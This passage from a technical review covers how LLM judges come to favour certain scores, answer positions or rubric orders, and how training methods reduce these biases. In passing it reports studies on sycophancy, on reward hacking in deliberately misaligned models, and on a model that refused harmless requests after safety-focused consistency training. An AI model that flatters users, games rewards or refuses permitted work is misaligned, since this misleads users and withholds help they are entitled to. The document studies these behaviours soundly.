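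| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark unless the reward linked them. On JudgeBench, it helped more even without that link, lowering the share of changed verdicts from 32.9% to 27.7%. Adding the consistency reward lowered it only a little further, to 26.0%.

The consistency reward cut order-dependent verdicts by 8.1 points on the first benchmark, but only 4.8 points of that came from verdicts that became right in both orders. The remaining 3.3 points came from verdicts that became wrong in both. Accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%, so a user who ran the judge only once would get about as many wrong verdicts as before, though fewer of them would depend on the order.

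#### Training a scorer from comparisons

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Their data had no gold scores, so the judge scored the two responses in a pair separately and received a reward of 1 if it gave the better one the higher score.

This judge can't favor the first answer, but it can give both answers the same score. Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 25.1% of pairs before training to 9.4% after, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 42.9% to 53.8%. These results are the most relevant in this section to numerical bias, because a judge that overuses one number will produce many ties, and ties earn no reward.

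However, fewer ties don't necessarily mean less numerical bias. Scores can have decimals, so a judge could give almost every answer about an 8 and still separate two of them with 7.8 and 8.1. The judge also doesn't learn from the reward what each number should mean, because scores of 2 and 3 get the same reward as 8 and 9 if the order is right, whatever the rubric says about those levels.

### Changing quality and leaving the rest alone

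The methods so far require someone to name the cue in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces Crome, a training method for reward models designed to avoid this. Crome uses a language model to identify the qualities that should determine the verdict, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and builds two kinds of additional training pairs.

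In the first kind, the language model rewrites an answer so that one of those qualities becomes better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The reward model has to prefer the better version. For the second kind, they attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now of any use, so the reward model should score them equally, even if one is longer or better formatted. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a tie is

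$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. Nobody has to list the surface features, because the two answers already differ in many of them.

With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% after ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, although it had not been trained on any of them. But in a version that scored each answer separately, Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

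Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as ties and got weaker results. They explain that rewriting an answer's style can accidentally change its content. Scoring prompts largely avoid this problem, because reversing the order of a rubric changes neither the text nor the criteria, so a researcher can easily create a perfect tie.

### From cues to score numbers

The four training methods target different biases, and only one of them produces results on scores:

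| Method | Trained against | Evidence on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware training | Twelve judgment biases, including length, authority and position | None |
| Epistemic Independence Training | Claims about majority opinion | None |
| J1 | Position of the answers | Fewer ties on a 0-to-10 scale |
| Crome | Unspecified surface features of an answer | None, because reward models write no digits |

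A judge trained to ignore length or position may still favour a particular number or change its scores when the rubric is reordered. Training against majority claims did not reduce position bias, even though both tests used the same questions and the same model. Rubric order, like answer position, is part of the prompt's structure, so training on persuasive claims seems unlikely to help with it. But J1's consistency reward would be easy to adapt. The judge would receive a reward of 1 only if it gave the gold score both when the rubric ran from 1 to 5 and when it ran from 5 to 1.

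Such a reward could reduce prompt-induced shift but make numerical bias worse. In the earlier example, 60% of the gold scores are 4 and the other four scores account for 10% each. If a judge can't tell the texts apart and gives each score as often as it occurs in the data, it matches the gold score 40% of the time. If it always answers 4, it matches 60% of the time, so reinforcement learning would push it towards giving every text a 4. Partial credit for near misses doesn't solve this. With a reward that starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for each point of error, always answering 4 earns 0.83 on average, while the varied answers earn 0.73.

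A supervised judge in the same position would also favour 4, but it would keep some probability on the other scores, which the weighted mean and the calibration methods can use. If reinforcement learning trains the judge to give the same score every time, those methods have no such probability to use. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down, and balanced gold scores remove the incentive to favour 4 in particular. Rewarding correct pair rankings would also help, because a judge that gives every text a 4 ties every pair and gets no reward. A team could combine this reward with one for matching the gold score under several rubric orders, to penalise both constant and unstable scores.

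## Could general post-training be changed so that the bias does not arise?

The training methods so far turn a finished model into a dedicated judge that grades or compares texts and may have no other use. But many people use a general assistant as their judge, which is biased toward certain scores. If the developer could change the assistant's post-training so that the bias never arose, these users would not have to correct it.

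Sato and colleagues regard their own remedies, such as changing the score range, as treating the symptoms. They call for research on how post-training could be changed, and propose testing "various alignment strengths". They didn't run such a test, and they note that it would be expensive for them to post-train large models. They don't define "strength", but a developer can vary it in several ways. Other researchers have tried most of these and measured the effects on diversity, calibration, sycophancy or benchmark accuracy. Only one of those experiments, from 2024, included a judging task, and in it the model compared answers instead of scoring them.

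### The KL penalty

RLHF searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of $\pi_0$. A small $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so it means strong alignment.

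Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what $\beta$ does when raters disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefer answer $y$ to the only alternative, the best model under this objective gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that favours neither answer, an answer that 80% of raters prefer gets a probability of 99.9999%.

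Suppose the two answers are the scores 7 and 8. For a mediocre text, 60% of raters prefer an 8, and for a good one 80% do. The trained model's mean scores would then be:

| $\beta$ | Mediocre text | Good text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 7.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 7.69 | 7.94 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 7.98 | 8.00 | 0.02 |

At the usual strength, the difference between the texts almost disappears. But the difference is largest at $\beta = 0.5$, so the weakest alignment isn't necessarily the best for a judge. The example holds only if the preference data cover scores, or if sharpening learned on other answers carries over to scores.

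*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This guarantee is of little use for a judge, since a probability of 0.0001% satisfies it.

The KL penalty can matter in practice. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to turn questions into database queries. Without the penalty, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely its probabilities are spread, collapsed within about 40 steps, and accuracy then levelled off. In another run, $\beta$ started at 0.005 and fell to 0.001 at step 40 and zero at step 80. Entropy stayed higher in that run, and accuracy rose for longer.

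However, leaving out the KL penalty doesn't always reduce diversity. The reinforcement learning stage studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* didn't use it. That stage raised diversity by 4 percentage points in the Think line and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct line, measured against the base model's diversity.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a stronger penalty preserves diversity if the base model is already capable, but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. If the base model is weak, the penalty can stop it from learning skills it lacks, which for a judge could include following the rubric.

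### Objectives and data that preserve diversity

The KL penalty does two jobs at once, since

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) - H(\pi, \pi_0).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards varied output, while the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_0)$ penalises answers that the starting model would find unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

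$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_0),$$

which is ordinary RLHF when $\eta = \beta$. (They write $\alpha$ for $\eta$.) A developer can raise $\eta$ to make the output more varied without tying the model more closely to $\pi_0$. At $\eta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the raters' preferences in proportion, apart from the influence of the starting model.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with this method and with DPO. At similar levels of diversity, their model wrote better chat answers than the DPO model at a raised temperature. They also report better calibration on multiple-choice questions, meaning the model's confidence was closer to how often it was right. They did not test their model as a judge.

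The new objective may have no advantage over adjusting the temperature when a judge replies with a single digit. In theory, the objective gives each complete answer the probability it would have under DPO, raised to the power $\beta/\eta$ and rescaled. Temperature does the same to the probability of each token. If the answer is one token, a user could therefore get the same scores from the DPO model by setting the temperature to $\eta/\beta$. The new objective could still help a judge that writes its reasoning first, because a high temperature can garble the reasoning.

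Some sharpening is also useful, because favouring the majority filters out random errors by raters. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data used by Slocum and colleagues, who think much of this disagreement was random error. They got the best results with $\eta$ between the usual value and 1.

The breadth of supervised fine-tuning data seems to affect how much output diversity a model keeps. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think line lost the most diversity at this stage, and it learned from reasoning written by only two models. The Instruct line's data came from more sources, and that line recovered a median of 40% of the diversity the Think model had lost, though retraining a collapsed model may explain part of the recovery. The models in the study answered questions and wrote texts but did not grade any texts.

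### Averaging the weights before and after post-training

The first side effect of post-training that researchers noticed was a fall in accuracy on some benchmarks, which they called an "alignment tax". In 2024, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce it by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. They measured accuracy and how well the model predicted text, but not its confidence.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, extended this to calibration. In its simplest form, the method computes

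$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the post-trained one). Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Post-training raised this error in all seven models they tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For Gemma-3-12B it went from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Averaging recovered much of the calibration. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on two other benchmarks were:

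| Benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Accuracy, averaged | Calibration error, post-trained | Calibration error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH ($\lambda = 0.9$) | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA ($\lambda = 0.7$) | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The gains in accuracy over the better parent are small enough to be due to chance, especially if the researchers picked $\lambda$ by its results on the same benchmark. Calibration error falls by much more.

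However, as $\lambda$ rose, the models did better on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, while their calibration on MMLU-Pro got worse. Reducing overconfidence may therefore mean accepting a model that follows instructions less well, which is the trade-off a judge should avoid.

Hu and colleagues did not have the averaged models grade texts. The closest test is SimBench, in which a model predicts how people's answers are distributed. The best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the base model. This is encouraging for grading, where a model's scores also have a human distribution to match.

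Averaging would also greatly reduce the compute needed for the experiment that Sato and colleagues lacked the resources to run, because averaging needs no training and can run without a GPU. All four of their model pairs are public. Someone could average each pair at, say, five values of $\lambda$ and have the averaged models grade the same translations. This would vary the strength of post-training as a whole, so it would not show which stage causes the bias.

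### Grading tasks in the general training data

A developer could also add grading examples to the general assistant's training data, with equal numbers at each quality level and varied rubrics, as described earlier for dedicated judges. These examples could be a small share of the data. The supervised stage of the Instruct line in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used about 2.2 million examples, and 1% of that is about 22,000, which matches the number of pairs Whitehouse and colleagues used to train their judges.

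None of the experiments covered here tests this, and later training stages could undo the effect of changing supervised fine-tuning. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a further 23% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning, so a well-spread score distribution might narrow again unless the preference data also included grading. In the reinforcement learning stage, a reward for exact matches with the gold score would favour the most common score, as noted earlier.

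Training on varied prompts may also be less effective than it seems. In their work on irrelevant formatting changes, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 52 language tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues. That study found that fine-tuning small sets of added weights on varied prompt formats did not consistently make the models more robust. The result may not hold for full training on a large mixture, but it suggests that variety alone may not remove the shift.

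### Consistency training

Consistency training needs no gold scores. The model answers a plain prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt contains an irrelevant addition. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this at Google DeepMind on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The version that trains on the model's own replies gave these results, in percent:

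| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion, before → after | Accuracy on plain questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 |

The models became less sycophantic with little or no loss of accuracy. The same procedure could train a judge to give a text the same score whether the rubric lists the scores from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1.

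The difficulty is choosing which score to copy. Irpan and colleagues could assume that the model does better without the user's suggestion, but a rubric has no equivalent unbiased version. Li and colleagues found that the standard order isn't reliably more accurate than the reversed one. If a text deserves a 3 and the judge gives it 4 under one order and 3 under the other, copying the 4 makes the judge consistently wrong. Averaging the judge's scores over balanced orders would give a better target, but it wouldn't correct numerical bias. A judge that gives nearly every text a 4 would learn to do so under every prompt.

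Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found this kind of entrenchment with other faults. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven forms of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, whereas reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward) usually became less common. They suggest that this training weakens behaviour that varies between prompts and reinforces behaviour that is stable. If so, it should reduce score shifts caused by rubric order but could strengthen a bias towards one score that persists across prompts.

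The one experiment with a judging task was discouraging. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist suggested answers. The suggestions were random, so some were correct and the model could not learn to reject them all. On new tasks, training cut the effect of such suggestions by 86% and reduced most of the other biases they tested. But when the model compared two answers, swapping their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Training the model instead on its own ordinary answers, with no consistency element, lowered the figure to 48%.

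Chua and colleagues suspect that position bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to ignore. Changing the order of a rubric doesn't add misleading text either. But they never swapped the answers during training, so their results don't show whether training on reordered rubrics would work.

### When judges label the next model's data

Biased judges can also influence later models. A developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better ones, and preference tuning trains the next model to write similar answers. That model may then become the judge for another round. Some preference data already come from model judges. For example, the data for the Instruct line in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* included pairs judged by GPT models.

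A model trained this way learns from the chosen answers without seeing their scores, so a judge's favourite score doesn't pass directly to the model unless the developer also uses the judge's scores as examples of grading. The favourite score can still do harm by creating ties. If a judge gives both answers an 8, the developer has to discard the pair or choose arbitrarily.

The bias could also arise less directly. Sato and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which LLM judges preferred text that a language model finds predictable. Training on such judges' labels would sharpen a model's output in the same way as training on labels from human raters who prefer typical text. Suppose each round starts from the last model and raises its probabilities to the power 1.5. A 60% preference for one of two answers would become 65% after one round and 80% after three. If the developer instead returns to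 a fresh base model each time, the sharpening doesn't accumulate in this way, though each new model still learns from biased labels.

The closest measurement comes from Africa and Mani. In one of their methods, a model scored its own answers from 0 to 5 and then trained on the answers with those scores attached. Sycophancy rose by an average of 6 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.7 points when models trained on their own answers without scoring or selection. This suggests that self-assessment can reinforce a fault, but Africa and Mani tested only a single round and reported sycophancy, not the distribution of the scores. The models were also deliberately made sycophantic, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary models.

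### Objections to changing general post-training

A change to general post-training affects everything the model does, most of which is unrelated to grading. When Irpan and colleagues used consistency training to make Gemini 2.5 Flash resist attempts to bypass its safety rules, its compliance with harmful requests on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of 105. The researchers expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests would fix this. Averaging weights has a similar risk, since Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as the model moved closer to its base version.

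More varied prose may not bring better scores either. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the variety of wording in the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure, while the variety of their meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. If variety in wording doesn't guarantee variety in meaning, it is weak evidence about the probabilities of score digits. Some of the loss of diversity was also desirable. On a set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from less variety among correct answers, and the rest came from producing fewer wrong ones. A judge likewise needs to spread its probability across scores only where the right score is uncertain.

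Correcting the scores afterwards, with the methods described earlier, is also cheaper than retraining, and a user can do it without waiting for the developer. Those methods can do little for a judge that puts almost all its probability on one score. Only the developer can change such a model, but a user who has a choice of judges can switch to one whose scores are less concentrated.

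## What happens to instruction-following when a judge is trained against bias?

A judge should give a text the same grade whether the rubric lists the best level first or last, but it should reconsider the grade when the user asks about accuracy instead of fluency. The order of the levels and the criterion are both part of the prompt, so training that makes a judge less sensitive to the order may also make it less sensitive to the criterion. A judge can therefore become less biased because it follows instructions less closely.

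### Ignoring the prompt and obeying it

A reversed scale shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose a rubric runs from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and a user reverses it so that 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor. A judge that follows the rubric gives an excellent text a 5 on the original scale and a 1 on the reversed one. A judge that gives it a 5 both times is biased, because it gives good texts high numbers whatever the numbers mean, and it also fails to follow the reversed rubric. Yet its scores would look perfectly stable to anyone who compared the raw numbers.

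A training objective can contain the same mistake. One way to reduce prompt-induced shift is to penalise the squared difference between a judge's scores for the same text under two prompts. With a reversed scale, the effect depends on whether the trainer first converts the second score back by subtracting it from 6. For an excellent text, the penalties would be:

| Judge | Score when 5 is best | Score when 1 is best | Penalty on raw scores | Penalty after conversion |
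|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric | 5 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Gives good texts high numbers regardless | 5 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Gives every text a 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing differences in raw scores when the scale is reversed would teach the judge to ignore the scale's numbering. Converting the scores to the same direction first fixes that, but a judge can still avoid the penalty by giving every text a 3, the midpoint in both directions. The training objective therefore also needs gold scores.

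More generally, let $s(x, p)$ be the score for text $x$ under prompt $p$, and let $g$ be a change to the prompt that turns each old label $y$ into $\pi_g(y)$. If $g$ leaves the criteria alone, an obedient judge satisfies

$$s(x, g(p)) = \pi_g\big(s(x, p)\big).$$

Reordering a rubric should leave the score unchanged, so $\pi_g(y) = y$ (invariance). If a five-point scale is reversed, the score should change with the labels, so $\pi_g(y) = 6 - y$ (equivariance). No such formula covers a change of criterion, because the right score then depends on the text being judged. Checking whether the judge responded correctly therefore requires new gold scores.

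When the flip rate falls, we therefore also need to measure how often the judge changes its scores when the criteria change. Suppose a judge changes 30% of its scores when the rubric is reordered, and 70% when a new criterion should change all of them. Training then lowers the first figure to 8%. If the second rises to 90%, the judge is following the rubric more closely, but if it falls to 20%, the judge has largely stopped using the rubric.

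Removing a bias doesn't have to make a judge worse at recognising answers that follow instructions. A calibration method from Zhou and colleagues (2024) subtracts an estimate of surface quality from the judge's score. In one version, the score is the answer's probability under a tuned model and the estimate is its probability under an untuned one. Fluent text is likely under both models, so the subtraction cancels much of the reward for fluency, whereas only the tuned model should favour answers that follow the instruction. With the early OpenAI models text-davinci-003 and davinci-002, average accuracy on LLMBar rose from 48.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy on its natural pairs rose from 70.0% to 71.5%. The judge became better at recognising answers that follow an instruction, but this doesn't show that it followed its own instructions any better.

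### How well current judges follow a reversed scale

The audit of reversed scales by Kim and colleagues measures obedience to the numbering directly. Seven general-purpose judges graded texts from five benchmarks with the normal numbering, with the reversed numbering, and with the normal numbering again. The difference $\Delta$ defined earlier, which the researchers call a deficit, is positive if the reversal changed more grades than a repeat run did. In percentage points, the deficits were:

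| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| gpt-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

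MT-Bench has ten possible scores and the other benchmarks have five, so deficits can be compared only within a column. Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and 30 exceed 2 points, which Kim and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters in practice. The confidence interval lies entirely above zero for 25 of those 30. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

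The figures for the commercial models are rough. Their agreement rates on BiGGen Bench are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests they come from about 120 of the 2,780 responses. On that benchmark, gpt-5-mini has a deficit of 0.8 points, with an interval that extends to 10 points.

The judges mostly followed the reversed scale but graded somewhat differently under it. On a ten-point scale, conversion turns a score of $n$ into $11 - n$, which never equals $n$, so a judge that ignored the new numbering and kept giving the same scores would have zero agreement between the two numberings. Actual agreement on MT-Bench was roughly 50% to 62%, so none of the judges did this. Exact agreement doesn't measure how far the remaining grades moved, but complete inversions must have been rare, at least for Gemma, because two reversed runs on MT-Bench identified the better answer as accurately as one normal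 and one reversed run did.

The unfamiliar reversed numbering also made one judge, gpt-4o-mini, slightly less consistent. On part of SummEval, it repeated 90.2% of its scores under the normal numbering and 86.6% under the reversed one. Only 65.0% of its scores agreed between the two numberings, 25.2 points below the normal repeat rate. The deficit is still 23.4 points when measured against the average of the two repeat rates, so the added inconsistency explains little of it.

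The effect was larger where the judge had less to check a response against. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit for coherence or relevance and their smallest for consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary's claims. On BiGGen Bench, grounding in a given text was the least affected ability, and reasoning about other people's beliefs was among the three most affected for six judges. Kim and colleagues suggest that an external reference anchors the judgment, but only as a hypothesis, since grades for safety moved a good deal even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

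Rankings of whole systems were steadier than individual grades. On SummEval, the rank correlation between the two numberings ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and for six judges it was within 0.03 of the correlation between two identical runs. On BiGGen Bench, reversing the numbering changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges, but that comparison involves only four systems.

#### Averaging the two directions

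Kim and colleagues propose averaging each normal score with the converted reversed one. Compared with a single normal run, this raised the correlation with human grades in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. Averaging any two runs should beat a single run, so they also compared the mixture with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, using four open-weight judges on five benchmarks. The mixture did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 judge-benchmark combinations. For Gemma on RewardBench, the mixture was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs, so Gemma may just grade better there with the reversed scale.

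Averaging scores from both scale directions means the user doesn't have to choose one, but it can't make a judge follow the scale it is given. If a judge gives an excellent text a 5 both when 5 is best and when 1 is best, the converted scores are 5 and 1, which average to 3.

### Signs of loss in fine-tuned judges

Kim and colleagues tested no judge trained against bias. Most of the evidence on how such training can weaken instruction-following comes from judges that developers fine-tuned for grading in general. One of the clearest cases is JudgeLM's handling of reference answers.

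In small-scale tests, Zhu and colleagues trained one judge on prompts without reference answers and then tested it on prompts that had them. It agreed with GPT-4 on 73.1% of pairs, compared with 80.2% for a judge trained with references. Adding references also worsened its position bias. It chose whichever answer came first in 29.4% of pairs, up from 19.8% when it was tested without references. A judge trained with references and tested without them did almost as well as one trained without them, agreeing with GPT-4 on 75.7% of pairs compared with 75.9%, although the paper describes the same problem in this direction. Mixing the two formats in training, as described earlier, avoided the loss.

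#### Judges that behave like classifiers

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found broader failures in JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and PandaLM, another early judge. They gave each judge tasks from the others' test sets, with small changes to its usual prompt:

| Judge | Training task | Accuracy when comparing two answers (JudgeLM's test) | Correlation when scoring one answer (Prometheus's test) |
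|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Comparing | 82.4% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Comparing | 66.4% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.8% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Scoring | 24.6% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | General model | 84.2% | 0.742 |

JudgeLM and Prometheus each did best on its own test, which resembles its training data. Prometheus's accuracy of 24.6% is partly due to the unfamiliar form of the task. When it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, accuracy rose to 54.2%.

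In the most direct test of instruction-following, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts for JudgeLM and PandaLM to ask for an explanation before the verdict. Both models kept to the format they were trained on and wrote no explanation first.

They also asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one aspect of an answer, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and compared the results with those from the judges' ordinary prompts. They conclude that the judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions, because naming the aspect made little difference. In eight of the nine comparisons, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.1 points lower with the specific prompt. In the ninth, however, naming safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J could still use an instruction about what to assess.

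Another experiment by Huang and colleagues provides weaker evidence. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, which they read as a sign of lost flexibility. But the examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the same test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the examples may have been unhelpful to any judge.

Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because fine-tuning on one task with one prompt template turns a language model into a classifier. They trained DeBERTa, which can't generate text and is about a twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B, on the same data as the judges. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost as high as JudgeLM itself. On Prometheus's test, its scores correlated at 0.95 with those of a generative Vicuna judge trained on the same data, whose own scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.63.

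This shows that the generative judge had learned much the same function as the classifier on the training task, but it doesn't show that the judge had forgotten how to do other tasks. To say that the judges "lost" an ability would also require a measurement before training, and the study compares them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with their own starting models. PandaLM started from the original LLaMA, a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, so it had little of that ability to lose. JudgeLM started from Vicuna, whose 13-billion-parameter version usually failed to produce a readable pair of scores, as noted earlier.

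The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues compares one judge, Selene-Mini, with its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B. Selene-Mini agreed with the correct preference in 80.2% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 62.2% for Llama. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, it agreed in 24.9%, compared with 30.3% for Llama. Specialised training thus brought a large gain on RewardBench and a small loss, of only about 19 pairs, on JudgeBench.

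#### New questions and newer models

A judge's training data also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges trained on answers from older, weaker models evaluate answers from newer, stronger ones, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The researchers trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both.

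They define how future-proof a judge is as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

where $J_{\text{weak}}$ is the judge trained on the weaker models' answers and the subscript of Acc gives the source of the test answers. On the mathematics problems, this was negative for every judge and training method. A negative value alone could mean that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining on strong models' answers consistently improved accuracy on them, most of all with DPO, so part of the fall came from outdated training data. In the other direction, judges trained on the stronger models' answers lost little on the weaker ones, and some even did better than judges trained for them.

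Every judge was also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from its training data. Memory could explain some of this gap. A judge that has seen a problem many times may have learned its solution, and can then recognise a correct answer without assessing the working.

The study measures accuracy rather than instruction-following, and all its prompts require the same kind of verdict. Its results still matter for debiasing because a judge trained on counterexamples written by one year's models may miss the convincing mistakes that newer models make.

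### Testing format, rubric adherence and general ability separately

"Instruction-following" covers several abilities that training could affect differently, and each needs its own test:

| Ability | Test | Sign of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Ask for formats missing from the training data, such as an explanation before the score | More unreadable replies, or replies in the old format |
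| Rubric adherence | Reverse the numbering, replace the criterion, or limit it to one aspect | Converted scores disagree more, or scores stop responding to the criterion |
| General instruction-following | IFEval or a similar benchmark of instructions that a program can check | The model carries out fewer instructions |

A trained judge could pass the format test and fail the others. JudgeLM produced a readable verdict for every question in its own test, but this doesn't show whether it can follow prompts that ask for something else. Format training can also improve one kind of judgment and worsen another. When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty for badly formatted replies from their reinforcement learning, agreement fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench but rose from 60.7% to 63.4% on RMB.

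On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, the four judges that Huang and colleagues tested were right in 17% to 47% of cases, and GPT-4 in 64% to 77%. But LLMBar tests rubric adherence only indirectly, because its instructions are for the writers of the answers, not the judge. A judge could do well on it by checking only whether answers follow instructions, and then ignore a user's request to grade only the grammar. Reversing the scale or changing the criterion tests whether the judge follows the scoring prompt.

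Debiasing studies have mostly not tested general instruction-following. The four benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues describe as a view of "general capability" all test how well the model judges pairs of answers, so the slight drop after bias-aware training is a drop in judging accuracy. The main results for JudgeLM and for the 2024 work on contrasting answers also cover only judging. The consistency-training experiments on general assistants came closer by checking accuracy on plain questions, but a model can answer those correctly and still ignore a word limit.

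Each test also needs to compare the judge trained against bias with the starting model, to see whether anything has changed. A second comparison, with a judge trained for just as long on ordinary grading examples, is needed because any kind of judge training could have caused the change.

### Ways to preserve the ability

#### Mixing in ordinary tasks

The simplest way to protect instruction-following is to keep some ordinary instructions in the training data, because a model can lose any ability that training no longer rewards. Chiang and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they continued training a judge on squared error alone and the judge began to leave its reasoning unfinished. If ordinary tasks make up a tenth of the data, a judge trained on 100,000 grading examples also needs about 11,000 ordinary examples.

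A team that doesn't have the starting model's original data can have that model answer a set of ordinary prompts and train on its answers. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the judge, the average loss on such answers is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi).$$

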